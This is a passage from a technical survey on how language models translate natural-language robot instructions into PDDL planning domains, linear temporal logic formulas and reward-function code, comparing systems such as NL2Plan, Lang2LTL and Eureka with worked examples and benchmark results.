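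People could correct the errors without writing any PDDL. GPT-4 translated each action into English, a person replied with a correction (for example, that nobody can pick up an item once it has been mashed), and GPT-4 edited the file. Fixing the 56 factual errors took 59 such messages. With the corrected domains, a classical planner solved 95% of the household tasks and 100% of the Logistics tasks, while GPT-4 planning alone solved 15% and 0%. Experts found the errors in this trial, so it didn't test whether ordinary users would find them.

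Even the corrected household domain lacked some constraints that most people take for granted. The planner sometimes had the robot put a knife down on a toaster, because no precondition ruled this out.

In *NL2Plan*, Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp (2024) tried to do without the expert. Given a few sentences of English, GPT-4 lists the object types, arranges them in a hierarchy, lists the actions, writes each action in PDDL, and writes the problem file for a planner to solve. The system solved 10 of 15 tasks, compared with 2 for GPT-4 planning alone. In two of the five failures it reported that it had found no plan, and in the other three it returned a wrong plan.

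To save money, the researchers had GPT-4 write each domain file for an easy task and then reused the file for harder ones. The Tyreworld file worked for the easy task despite a serious flaw. Lowering a car should free the jack under it, but in this file the robot already needed a jack to lower the car. The flaw mattered only in a harder task that involved lowering a car. One successful plan is therefore weak evidence that a domain file is correct, since the plan tests only the actions it contains.

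### Comparing two domain files

Expert review is slow and somewhat subjective, so researchers have looked for automatic measures. The graph comparison used for problem files does not work for domain files. Problem files for the same domain share a vocabulary and have a fixed list of objects, but two domain files may use different predicates, and one may split into two actions what the other does in one. A domain file also has to be right for infinitely many possible problems.

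The simplest measure counts differences in the text. Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, define the error of a generated action *a*′, compared with a reference action *a*, as:

|pre(*a*) △ pre(*a*′)| + |add(*a*) △ add(*a*′)| + |del(*a*) △ del(*a*′)|

Here *A* △ *B* is the set of items in exactly one of the two sets. The faulty `pick-up` action has an error of 1. So does an action with one redundant but harmless precondition, which is why Oswald and colleagues think the error is a poor measure of quality.

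They prefer to compare plans. For a given problem, a planner finds a set of plans *P* using the reference domain and a set *P*′ using the generated domain. A validator then checks each set in the other domain. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, turn the result into a score:

score = ½ × (share of *P* valid in the generated domain + share of *P*′ valid in the reference domain)

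Suppose we take only the shortest plan from each domain in the tray example. The five-action plan still works in the faulty domain, so the first share is 1. The three-action plan fails in the reference domain, so the second share is 0, and the score is 50%. The two shares also show the direction of the error. An overly permissive domain accepts the reference plans but produces plans that fail in the reference domain, while an overly restrictive one tends to do the opposite.

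But the faulty domain scores 100% if none of the test problems has one item standing on another. A perfect score therefore doesn't prove that the two domains are the same, although a lower score does prove that they differ.

In the 2024 study, Oswald and colleagues compared plans this way for seven open models and nine domains. The task was fairly easy, since the models had the right predicates and wrote only one action at a time in an otherwise correct domain. The best model, LLaMA-2-70b, wrote valid PDDL 94% of the time, but the resulting domain passed the comparison only 25% of the time. In 44% of cases, the planner found no plan with the new action. In another 12%, it found plans that failed in the reference domain. These cases are more dangerous, because a robot would have tried to carry out the faulty plan.

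### Learning from the environment

A robot in a new house has no reference domain, but it can try things out. Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, gave GPT-4 the list of objects, the names and parameters of the actions, and an environment that showed whether an action could be executed. Their method compares random sequences of up to ten actions, which they call exploration walks:

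1. GPT-4 writes several candidate domain files.
2. A program takes random walks that work in the environment and measures the share *a* that also work in the generated domain. It then takes walks from the generated domain and measures the share *b* that work in the environment.
3. The program keeps the candidate with the highest score, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*).
4. GPT-4 receives a sequence of actions up to the point where one failed, along with the state at that point, and tries again. There are at most four rounds.

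This formula is the harmonic mean, which gives a domain that permits everything a score close to zero. An ordinary average would give such a domain at least 50%, because every walk from the environment can be executed in it.

The method solved 66% of tasks on average across ten domains, counting the best of four runs on each. A version with only one candidate at a time solved 34%, and GPT-4 planning alone solved 29%. A domain's score didn't always match the share of tasks solved. For Barman, a cocktail-making domain, GPT-4 wrote a version that scored perfectly but solved no tasks, presumably because ten random steps rarely get far into making a cocktail. One version of the Movie domain scored 0.07 but solved every task.

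The method also has a problem with prohibitions. A real house lets a robot walk through the bedroom, so some of the random walks from the house will go through it. A domain file that correctly contains the bedroom rule rejects those walks and loses points, and the feedback then encourages the translator to remove the rule. The tray has a similar problem if the gripper is strong enough to lift it with the glass on top, because the environment reports that the action worked. Trial and error can teach a translator what is possible, but it can't show which of the possible actions the person has ruled out. Anyone using such a loop would have to keep the person's rules out of its reach. (Random exploration in a real kitchen would also be a bad idea, so the method needs a simulator.)

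### Plans that should work and plans that should fail

The 2026 system by Oswald and colleagues corrects a generated domain using a few solved problems from the reference domain. It gives the language model plan feedback when a plan that should work fails in the generated domain, and landmark feedback when the generated domain's plans lack a necessary step. In the tray example, every correct plan takes the glass off the tray, so the model would get landmark feedback if none of its domain's plans did. Plan feedback can't reveal the missing precondition, because the correct five-action plan also works in the faulty domain.

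The researchers ran each method 20 times on each of eight domains. They either picked feedback messages at random or searched over several of them, continuing from the version of the domain in which the most known plans worked. With GPT-5-mini, the average score rose from 54% without feedback to 68% with plan feedback and search, and to 72% with landmark feedback and search. No type of feedback was best everywhere, and search sometimes did worse than picking messages at random.

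Domains with a perfect score remained uncommon. The best combination of model and method, which used the smaller GPT-5-nano, produced 46 in 160 runs. GPT-5-mini, using both kinds of feedback with search, produced at least one perfect domain for every task setting, but in one setting it succeeded only once in 20 runs. Without a reference domain, a user would not know which run to trust.

A more direct way to find missing preconditions is to list plans that should fail. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a prompt with two sets of test plans for a flawed domain. Plans in the first set must reach the goal, and each plan in the second must fail at a stated step after all earlier steps work. In the tray example, a plan that begins by picking up the loaded tray should fail at step one. This test would catch the missing `(clear ?x)` precondition, but someone has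 to think of the bad plan beforehand.

### Preconditions in more recent systems

In *SPAR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had language models write domain files for 30 drone applications, such as delivery, inspection and watering plants. For each action, the system searches its other domains for a similar one to use as an example. It replaces nouns and numbers with placeholders before comparing, so that actions with the same structure match even if their subjects differ. The system then prompts the model to identify which objects are involved, what must be true of each, and how each one changes. A syntax checker returns any errors to the model.

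A planner solved 95% of 270 problems using domains generated by GPT-4.1-mini. This shows only that the planner could reach the goals in the model's version of the world, so the researchers also tested each set of domains, generated and reference, with plans from the other. Plans from the reference domains worked in the generated domains more often than the reverse. Missing preconditions would produce this pattern, although other errors may have contributed.

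In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu found a similar weakness by comparing the text of the files. Nine models from 2025 each wrote about 100 domains using three methods. After up to three rounds of correction, 87% to 93% of the files were valid PDDL, depending on the method. The researchers scored how closely each action's details matched the reference, with 100 for an exact match. Effects averaged 61 to 70, and preconditions 57 to 64. This comparison also penalises harmless differences, so the gap between effects and preconditions is more informative than the scores.

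This is probably because people state effects but leave preconditions implicit. "Fly the plane to Paris" states the effect but not that the plane must first be at an airport. Having a second model review each action didn't help. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reviewer, the precondition score fell from 66 to 55.

The newest system, *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), does considerably better at producing plans that work. A language-model agent writes both PDDL files and chooses when to edit them, check the syntax, run the planner or ask for a review. The reviewer is a language model that receives the English description and the plan, but not the PDDL files. Laule and colleagues then ran the final plans in simulated environments that the agent never had access to.

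The plans worked for 89.6% of 106 problems. Earlier methods of writing PDDL, adapted to the same test, reached at most 45.3%, and language models planning directly reached at most 74.5%. Three of the four test domains were well known, including the Towers of Hanoi. The fourth was new and involved moving coloured rings between pegs. In that domain, models often produced plans that moved a ring from underneath another ring, the same mistake described earlier with the tray. The reviewer can catch it and suggest a correction.

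Laule and colleagues do not claim that the generated files are equivalent to the reference domains. Their test shows that one plan per problem worked, so a file could still lack a precondition that this plan didn't expose. That matters less if the system discards the file after one task, since only that plan will run. If people keep the file for later instructions, the error stays in it, but an expert's correction also benefits every later task. For a robot that does the same kinds of jobs every day, it therefore makes sense for a model to draft the domain file once and an expert to correct it, as Guan and colleagues did. The translator can then go back to writing only problem files.

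## Translating instructions into temporal logic

Unlike plain PDDL, linear temporal logic (LTL) lets the translator state a prohibition once for all actions, which leaves fewer chances to omit it. But LTL formulas are compact, and one wrong operator can cancel the prohibition.

### One sentence in three steps

Suppose somebody tells the household robot, "Whenever the alarm sounds, stay out of the kitchen until the all-clear." English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, distinguish three steps in translating such a sentence:

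1. Lifting replaces the phrases that refer to the robot's surroundings with placeholders.
2. Translation, in the narrow sense, turns the lifted sentence into a formula.
3. Grounding replaces each placeholder with a proposition that the robot's software can evaluate.

```
sentence   Whenever the alarm sounds, stay out of the kitchen until the all-clear.
lifted     Whenever prop_1, stay out of prop_2 until prop_3.
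formula    G(prop_1 → (¬prop_2 U prop_3))
grounded   G(sounding(smoke_alarm) → (¬robot_in(kitchen) U pressed(clear_button)))
```

After lifting, a sentence about a kitchen can have the same form as one about a warehouse or a traffic light. A model can so learn the patterns from examples in any field, and only grounding depends on the particular environment.

Each step can introduce errors. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a GPT model, asked only to insert placeholders, also dropped the word "eventually". The paper avoids this by using BERT, a smaller model that labels each word with the number of its placeholder, or with 0 if it has none, and so cannot change the wording. On inputs with 11 to 15 propositions, GPT-4 got the placeholders right about 70% of the time and BERT at least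 95%.

Lifting also requires deciding where a phrase ends. If one placeholder replaces all of "stay out of the kitchen" and the next step still adds a "not", the finished formula requires the robot to enter the kitchen. VLTL-Bench, a benchmark by English, Walker and colleagues, includes an "avoid" action to test for this kind of confusion.

A grounding error leaves the structure of the formula intact. If the house also has a burglar alarm, the translator may write `sounding(burglar_alarm)`, and the resulting formula would allow the robot to enter the kitchen during a fire.

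### One wrong operator

To compare some typical mistakes in the second step, let *a* mean that the alarm is sounding, *k* that the robot is in the kitchen, and *c* that someone is giving the all-clear.

| Mistake | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | G(*a* → (¬*k* U *c*)) | The robot stays out from the alarm until the all-clear |
| "Eventually" for "always" | F(*a* → (¬*k* U *c*)) | One moment without an alarm satisfies the formula for good |
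| Reversed implication | G((¬*k* U *c*) → *a*) | The robot may enter the kitchen while the alarm sounds |
| Wrong scope for "until" | G((*a* → ¬*k*) U *c*) | The robot may go back in when the alarm stops, before the all-clear |

The formula with F differs from the correct one by a single letter. An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false, and F requires the implication to be true at only one moment or more. Suppose the alarm is silent at moment 1 and sounds from moment 2 to moment 8, and the robot drives into the kitchen at moment 4. The silence at moment 1 satisfies the formula, so a planner could return this behaviour and a plan checker would accept it.

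The other two wrong formulas are each too weak in some cases and too strong in others. With the implication reversed, a robot that stays out of the kitchen all day breaks the rule, because before the alarm it is already staying out until the all-clear, but *a* is still false. With the wrong scope, somebody has to give the all-clear again and again forever, even if no alarm ever sounds.

Even the formula in the top row is open to dispute. U requires the all-clear to come eventually, so if nobody ever gives it, a robot that stays out forever still violates the formula. The weak until operator (W) drops this requirement and is arguably closer to what the person meant.

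Reversed implications are common in practice when a rule grants permission with an exception. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models a requirement that allows operators to override an automatic mode manually, except under two special conditions. GPT 5-mini's formula amounted to this:

G((automatic ∧ ¬condition_1 ∧ ¬condition_2) → X override_allowed)

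Under either special condition, the left-hand side is false and the implication is true, whether or not the system allows an override. The formula guarantees the permission but drops the exception, which was the part that restricted anything. Only 5 of 30 attempts at this requirement were correct. (People make mistakes with LTL too, which matters when they have to check a translation.)

Another requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could only listen. Of 30 attempts, 8 were correct, and many of the other formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. Across all 15 requirements in the study, the most common error was leaving out part of the sentence.

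### How the main systems work

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), an early system, relies on a person to correct the translation. A general-purpose model lists its partial translations along with the formula, for example pairing "do not hold at the same time" with ¬(g0 ∧ g1). The user can edit one of these pairs, and the model then tries again with the correction in its prompt. The system also queries the model several times and displays how often the answers agree. The conformal methods discussed later try to bound the error rate, which this agreement doesn't measure.

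To test nl2spec, five experts wrote 36 sentences they expected to be hard for a language model. One was "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand", which becomes (F b) → (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b)). Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, translated 44% of the sentences correctly on the first try and 86% after users corrected its partial translations. nl2spec does no grounding, so the user has to know which propositions the letters stand for.

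Lang2LTL, by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, grounds instructions in a map. Suppose the instruction is to go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank. GPT-4 picks out the two phrases that name places. The system converts each phrase and each map entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and matches the phrase to the nearest entry. Another model translates the lifted sentence, and the result is:

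F(walmart) ∧ (¬walmart U chase)

In tests on maps of 21 cities, finding the phrases and matching them to the map each succeeded about 98% of the time. Translating the lifted sentence was less reliable when the formula's pattern was not in the training data. The matching method always chooses the nearest entry, so if an instruction mentions a bank and the map has none, the system will still choose a place.

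In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) instead trained T5, a small translation model, on lifted versions of 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas created by language models and human annotators.

English, Simon and colleagues added grammar-constrained decoding to this approach. A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and T5 normally chooses from about 32,000. Their decoder blocks every token that would break the grammar of LTL at that point, which leaves at most 20. After "G(", for example, the model can write a proposition or a "not", but it can't write a closing bracket. The finished formula is always well formed. But the grammar allows F and G in the same places, so the model can still confuse them.

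*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for organisations that want to run a small model on their own computers. The system combines constrained decoding with retrieval. For each new sentence, it finds the most similar examples in a store of 137 and adds them to the prompt. On 70 requirements, without the retrieved examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote well-formed formulas 97% of the time, but only 50% were correct. With the examples, 76% were correct.

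Retrieved examples can also determine how the model interprets an ambiguous sentence. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could apply when both a and b are false, or when at least one is. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula stored with a similar example, the model's translation changed to match. An organisation could use this to enforce its own conventions, but one wrong example could also cause errors in the translation of every similar sentence.

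LTLGuard then runs a solver to check whether the formulas for a set of requirements contradict each other. In one test, the model translated "no request shall be granted" as "there is never a request". The solver exposed the mistake because the formula conflicted with another requirement, that some request will be made. In other runs, the model translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", so the system had to obey only one of them. A check for contradictions is unlikely to catch this, because joining formulas with "or" makes them easier to satisfy.

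*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) also used automatic checks during training. The model first writes a formula in stylised English, such as "always, if p, then eventually, q", and a program converts this to LTL by fixed rules. A checker rejects formulas that no behaviour can satisfy and formulas that every behaviour satisfies. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for output that passes. The reward does not measure faithfulness to the original sentence, but removing this training reduced the share of correct formulas from 28% to 18%.

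With the training, 94% of the outputs were well formed and 86% passed every check, but more than half of all outputs passed every check and were still wrong. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of these formulas by hand. In 41, an operator had the wrong scope, and in 28 the model had confused similar operators, such as until and weak until. Another 17 had a wrong, missing or invented proposition.

### Why the scores disagree

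The accuracies in the table below range from 7% to 100%. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in the table, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 1,475 formulas. They generated the formulas at random, turned them into English, and measured how often a model recovered an equivalent formula. A smaller test used instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions.

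| Test | Translator | Grounding required | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three older datasets (English and colleagues) | T5 trained on the same datasets | No | 99–100% |
| VLTL-Bench, lifted sentences (English and colleagues) | NL2TL | No | 100% |
| VLTL-Bench, full translation (English and colleagues) | NL2TL with GPT models | Yes | 46–60% |
| Requirements from 13 fields (Quansah and Bonnah) | Three prompted models from 2024 | Yes | 7–15% |
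| Requirements from 13 fields (Quansah and Bonnah) | NeuroNL2LTL | Yes | 28% |
| 15 real software requirements (Newcomb and Ochoa) | Six prompted models from 2025 | No | 63–83% |
| Random formulas (Bayat and colleagues) | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with examples | No | 69% and 67% |
| Robot among coloured regions (Bayat and colleagues) | Opus 4.7 | Yes | 48% |

The near-perfect scores come from datasets with many sentences but few formulas. One of the three older datasets has 2,130 sentences and only 39 different formulas, and the other two have 142 and 188 formulas. A model trained on such a dataset has probably seen almost every formula in the test. When English, Simon and colleagues trained their model on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, it scored 63%, 41% or 21%, depending on which dataset they left out. VLTL-Bench has thousands of sentences, but they follow 43 patterns.

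The formulas in the two largest 2026 tests are much more varied, and some are very complex. In the tests by Bayat and colleagues, accuracy fell as temporal operators were nested more deeply, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. The 69% is therefore hard to apply to a household robot, because few people would give one a rule with temporal operators nested nine levels deep, the maximum in these formulas.

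Grounding accounts for much of the drop on VLTL-Bench. In its warehouse tasks, "long chair" means `bench` and "glass for alcoholic beverage" means `wine_glass`. Even with the full list of objects and actions in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini matched only 34% of these phrases correctly. The scores for full translation seem too high. They nearly equal the share of formulas that accept one sample behaviour that should pass and reject one that should fail, a test that a wrong formula can also pass. That would explain how NL2TL scored 46% on the warehouse tasks even though no model grounded every phrase correctly in more than 13% of the sentences.

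Training can largely solve the problem if the vocabulary is known beforehand. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to choose the action first and then consider only objects of a suitable type. This raised full-translation accuracy on VLTL-Bench to between 93% and 98%. Without the warehouse in its training data, however, the model's score for choosing the right objects there fell from 94 to about 65 out of 100.

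Quansah and Bonnah's test also requires grounding, because the model has to choose the right propositions from those defined in the prompt. The models from 2024 failed mainly because they chose the wrong proposition or invented one. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models define their own propositions, so their study doesn't test grounding. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, known as few-shot prompting, explains little of the gap between the two studies. Newcomb and Ochoa gave two examples, while Quansah and Bonnah gave five in some runs, which raised GPT-4o's score only from 8% to 15%.

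The two studies also define a correct formula differently. Quansah and Bonnah require exact logical equivalence with a single reference formula. Newcomb and Ochoa judged the formulas by hand and used their own translations only as a guide. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers a related logic for groups of agents, argues against requiring exact equivalence because a faithful formula may use different names for the same propositions. The paper instead uses a language model to judge the meaning, though the model can make mistakes.

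LTLGuard's score on the 36 hard sentences from nl2spec depends on the scoring rule. After Andresel and colleagues removed overlapping examples from the store, the system matched the experts' intended formula for 50% of the sentences. The score rose to 64% when they also accepted other plausible readings.

Some apparent translation errors come from faults in the test sentences. Bayat and colleagues had language models paraphrase their sentences, then reviewed by hand the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly. They rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. If the requirements used by Quansah and Bonnah have similar faults, the models they tested are more accurate than reported. The 48% for the coloured regions may be too low for the same reason, since a smaller model had rephrased those instructions too.

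The age of the models also matters, but its effect is hard to isolate. In 2023, Codex translated 44% of the 36 nl2spec sentences correctly. Those sentences supplied most of the patterns in VLTL-Bench, and in 2026 Opus 4.7 got 32 of the 42 patterns right (76%) and GPT-5.5 got 31. The newer models are clearly better, but English, Walker and colleagues had already reported about 90% with the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini on sentences built from the same patterns. They had used GPT-4o to remove sentences that it flagged as nonsensical or incorrect, so the choice of sentences may matter as much as the choice of model.

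Newcomb and Ochoa's study is the closest to ordinary use, because people wrote the requirements for real software projects. On average, the models translated about three quarters of these requirements correctly on the first attempt. GPT 5.2 scored 83% and Gemini 3 Pro 81%, but with only 15 requirements, this difference is weak evidence that GPT 5.2 translates better.

Success rates also varied widely between requirements. Nine of the 15 were translated correctly in more than 80% of attempts, but the two about permissions described earlier were translated correctly in fewer than 30%. A current model can probably translate "never enter the bedroom" easily, but "you may use the kitchen except when the alarm is sounding" has the form that failed most often.

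Running a model several times makes it more likely to produce a correct formula. When Newcomb and Ochoa ran each model five times, at least one of the five formulas was correct for 87% to 93% of the requirements. But the five formulas often differed, so somebody has to recognise the correct one to benefit from the extra attempts.

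## Writing reward functions as code

A program can choose between several reward functions written by the language model. It trains a simulated robot on each one, measures how well each robot does the task, and keeps the reward function that produced the best robot. This only works if somebody has already defined what counts as doing the task well.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto stated this problem formally in 2010, and Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, adapted it to reward functions written as code. It has four parts:

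- a world model *M*, with its states, actions and transitions
- a set of possible reward functions
- a learning algorithm *A*, which takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy *A*(*R*)
- a fitness function *F*, which gives any policy a score for how well it does the task

The problem is to find the *R* for which *F*(*A*(*R*)) is highest.

For the bottle errand, *F* could be 1 if the robot delivers the bottle without entering the bedroom, and 0 otherwise. Training on *F* directly would probably fail. A robot that starts by moving its joints at random will almost never deliver a bottle, so nearly every attempt scores 0 and the algorithm has no basis for ranking them. A shaped reward function adds smaller scores along the way, for example for reaching the bottle, gripping it and carrying it closer to the pantry. These scores make learning easier, but they also change what the algorithm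 maximises. If the robot earns points for reducing its straight-line distance to the pantry, the reward may favour the route through the bedroom.

The definition scores the policy that training produces, which may not be the one that maximises *R*. A reward function can therefore succeed with one learning algorithm and fail with another, and it is hard to predict from the code which algorithms it will work with. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

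### From templates to free-form code

An early system gave the language model little freedom. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 work in two steps. It first filled in a template describing the robot's motion, with blanks for things like the height of the torso or the object that the hand should approach. It then turned the description into calls to a fixed set of reward functions. For "Open the drawer", the result might be:

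```
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")
set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1.0)
```

The first line rewards the robot for bringing its palm close to the handle, and the second for having the drawer fully open. Each call adds a term to the total reward:

*R* = −Σ *wᵢ* · *n*(*rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is the distance from the *i*th target, *n* turns it into a penalty that is zero at the target, and *wᵢ* is the weight. The solver is a controller that replans the robot's movements at every step, so a user can watch the result and correct it immediately.

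The system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a version in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills. Without the template, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the open drawer but none for bringing the hand to the handle.

But a template can only express what its designers foresaw. The template for the four-legged robot has blanks for position, speed, heading and the movement of each foot, but none for a place to avoid, so it could not express the bedroom rule. A translator that may write only a PDDL goal can't express that rule either.

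*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) removed the template and let GPT-4 write any Python function. The prompt describes the robot and the objects as Python classes, lists useful functions, and may include one worked example. Errors such as a nonexistent variable appeared in 13 of 100 functions written without an example and 10 of 100 written with one. Running the code and returning the error messages to GPT-4 removed nearly all of these errors. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, robots trained on the generated functions did about as well as, or better than, robots trained on expert-written ones.

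Reward code that runs without errors can still train the wrong behaviour. In one task, the robot had to stack a cube on another and let go. GPT-4's function gave 5 points per step once the cube was in place and released, and at most 3 points per step while the robot held it there. The trained robot stacked the cube but didn't let go. If the simulator ends an attempt as soon as it succeeds, the robot can get more total reward by holding on. Somebody watched the video and commented that the robot should release the cube, and GPT-4 revised the code. In the best case, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%.

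### How Eureka searches

Eureka replaces the person watching the video with the fitness function. For each task, it goes through these steps:

1. The prompt gives GPT-4 a description of the task, general advice on writing rewards, and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot can observe. This code supplies the variable names, so nobody has to describe the environment separately.
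2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains one policy on each function that runs.
4. *F* scores the 16 policies.
5. The best function goes back into the prompt with a report on its training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues did five separate runs of five rounds each for every task, generating up to 400 reward functions per task. Each run took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors.

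Writing 16 functions at a time protects against faulty code. Even if half of all functions crashed, all 16 would crash in the same round only about once in 65,000 rounds. In every environment, at least one function in the first round ran.

The report in step 5 lists how each component of the reward changed during training. A single score from *F* shows how good a policy is but not which line of code to change. For example, GPT-4 had written a reward for making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, with one component for speed and one for upright posture. The report showed the speed component rising from 1 to about 200 while the posture component stayed near 3.3. Both used exponentials, and the speed component had grown so large that posture hardly affected the total. GPT-4 rescaled both, which would reduce the speed component to about 3 at the same running speed, and added a penalty for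 using energy. The robot's score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

### One reward function, line by line

In another task, a robot arm has to open a cabinet drawer. Shortened and with simpler names, one of Eureka's functions for it is:

```
def reward(hand, finger_1, finger_2, handle, opening):
    near = 1 / (1 + 20 * distance(hand, handle))
    grip = exp(-20 * (distance(finger_1, handle)
                      + distance(finger_2, handle)))
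    pull = exp(20 * opening)
    return near + grip + pull
```

The first line lists the measurements the function uses: the positions of the hand, two fingers and the handle, and how far the drawer is open. `near` grows towards 1 as the hand approaches the handle. Even from half a metre away, moving closer raises it slightly, so the robot has something to learn from at the start. `grip` also has a maximum of 1, but it is almost zero until both fingers are within a few centimetres of the handle. `pull` equals 1 when the drawer is shut and grows exponentially as it opens. The last line adds the three together.

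The table shows the values at four moments, assuming that distances are in metres.

| Moment | `near` | `grip` | `pull` | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers 50 cm from the handle, drawer shut | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hand and fingers 1 cm from the handle, drawer shut | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Same grip, drawer open by 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| Same grip, drawer open by 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 2,441 | 2,442 |

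The fitness function for this task is much simpler. It is 1 if the drawer is open by more than 0.39, and 0 otherwise.

The robot could earn nearly the full reward without gripping the handle if it found a way to hook the drawer open with its wrist, because `near` and `grip` together are worth at most 2 points and an open drawer is worth thousands. These two components mainly guide the hand to the handle early in training. The function also has no penalty for pulling too hard, so it would reward a robot that yanked the drawer open.

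### Results on 29 simulated tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on nine tasks with various robots and 20 tasks for a pair of robotic hands, such as throwing an object from one hand to the other. Each task came with a fitness function *F* and a reward function written by the researchers who designed the task. To compare the rewards, Ma and colleagues trained five policies on each final reward function and averaged the policies' scores on *F*.

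The Eureka paper reports that Eureka outperformed the expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks. According to its breakdown, this figure includes ties. Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks: all nine in one group and 15 of the 20 in the other.

The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on *F* and 1 is the result of the expert-written reward:

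normalised score = (Eureka − *F* alone) / |expert − *F* alone|

A few scores on this scale were very large. The drawer function above scored 11.98 because training on the expert-written reward gave nearly the same result as training on *F* alone. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 to keep such cases from dominating the average. The limits are sensible, but the 52% depends partly on them.

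The comparison favored the experts in one way and Eureka in another. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the expert-written rewards. But Eureka could try hundreds of reward functions and keep the one that did best on *F*, the measure also used for the final comparison. The experts had presumably experimented too, but probably not on that scale.

In further tests, when GPT-4 received only the values of *F*, without the report on each component, the average normalised score on the first nine tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest drops on the harder tasks. Writing 32 functions at once also gave worse results than writing two rounds of 16. The template method of Yu and colleagues did about as well on simple tasks but much worse on difficult ones, even though Ma and colleagues built its templates partly from the expert-written rewards.

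### High scores from unexpected code

Eureka's functions were often unlike the experts'. Ma and colleagues scored each step of a training run with both the generated and the expert-written reward, then calculated the correlation between the two. It was mostly weak, tended to be weaker on harder tasks, and was negative in a few cases. The drawer function had a correlation of −0.30 but trained a much better policy than the expert's function did.

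A generated reward function can correlate negatively with an expert's and still reward the same behaviour. For example, both may be highest when a robot opens a drawer, but one may give more reward for the approach and the other for the pull. Comparing generated code with an expert's version is therefore a poor test of whether the generated code will work.

GPT-4's own explanations can also be misleading. In a task where a robotic hand turns an object to a target orientation, it added a component called `angular_velocity_penalty`, which it described as a penalty for spinning too fast. For speeds *v* above 5, the code subtracts:

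exp(−10 · (*v* − 5))

This penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the speed increases, from about 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 to 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so the fastest spinning receives almost no penalty. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, possibly by chance, since the search trains only one policy per function. Eureka keeps whichever function scores highest on *F*, whether or not the code matches its label.

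### People still define success

In Eureka, people wrote *F*, which defines success, and the language model writes the reward used for training. The search discards rewards that lead to poor scores on *F*. This protects against many of the model's translation mistakes, but only those that lower the score. If *F* leaves out part of the instruction, the search doesn't favor rewards that include it.

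The fitness functions in these tests leave out quite a lot:

| Task description, shortened | What *F* measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet | Whether the drawer is open by more than 0.39 | How hard the robot pulls |
| Run as fast as possible | Forward progress | Whether the gait is safe or natural |
| Pour water from the kettle into the bucket | Whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket | Whether any water comes out |

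A robot that held the kettle's spout next to the bucket without tilting it would get full marks.

The household rewards from earlier show the same effect. Suppose Eureka has to choose between penalties of 0.05, 0.5 and 10 for entering the bedroom, the hallway is slippery, and *F* checks only whether the bottle arrives. With a penalty of 10, the best policy was to stay in the kitchen, which scores 0, so the search rejects that reward. With a penalty of 0.05, the robot goes through the bedroom, delivers the bottle every time and gets a perfect score. An incomplete *F* can therefore catch a penalty that is too strong but miss one that is too weak.

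If *F* also checks that the robot never enters the bedroom, the policy that takes the shortcut scores 0 too. The person doesn't need to work out the right penalty, because the search can try different values. This helps because it is much easier to write "delivered and never in the bedroom" than to write a reward from which a robot can learn both. Eureka finds a way to train for a formal measure of success, but somebody still has to translate the instruction into that measure, which is the problem discussed in the earlier sections.

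Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an *F* that people can easily define. Some later systems instead have a language model or a person judge the behaviour.

### A slower gait that people preferred

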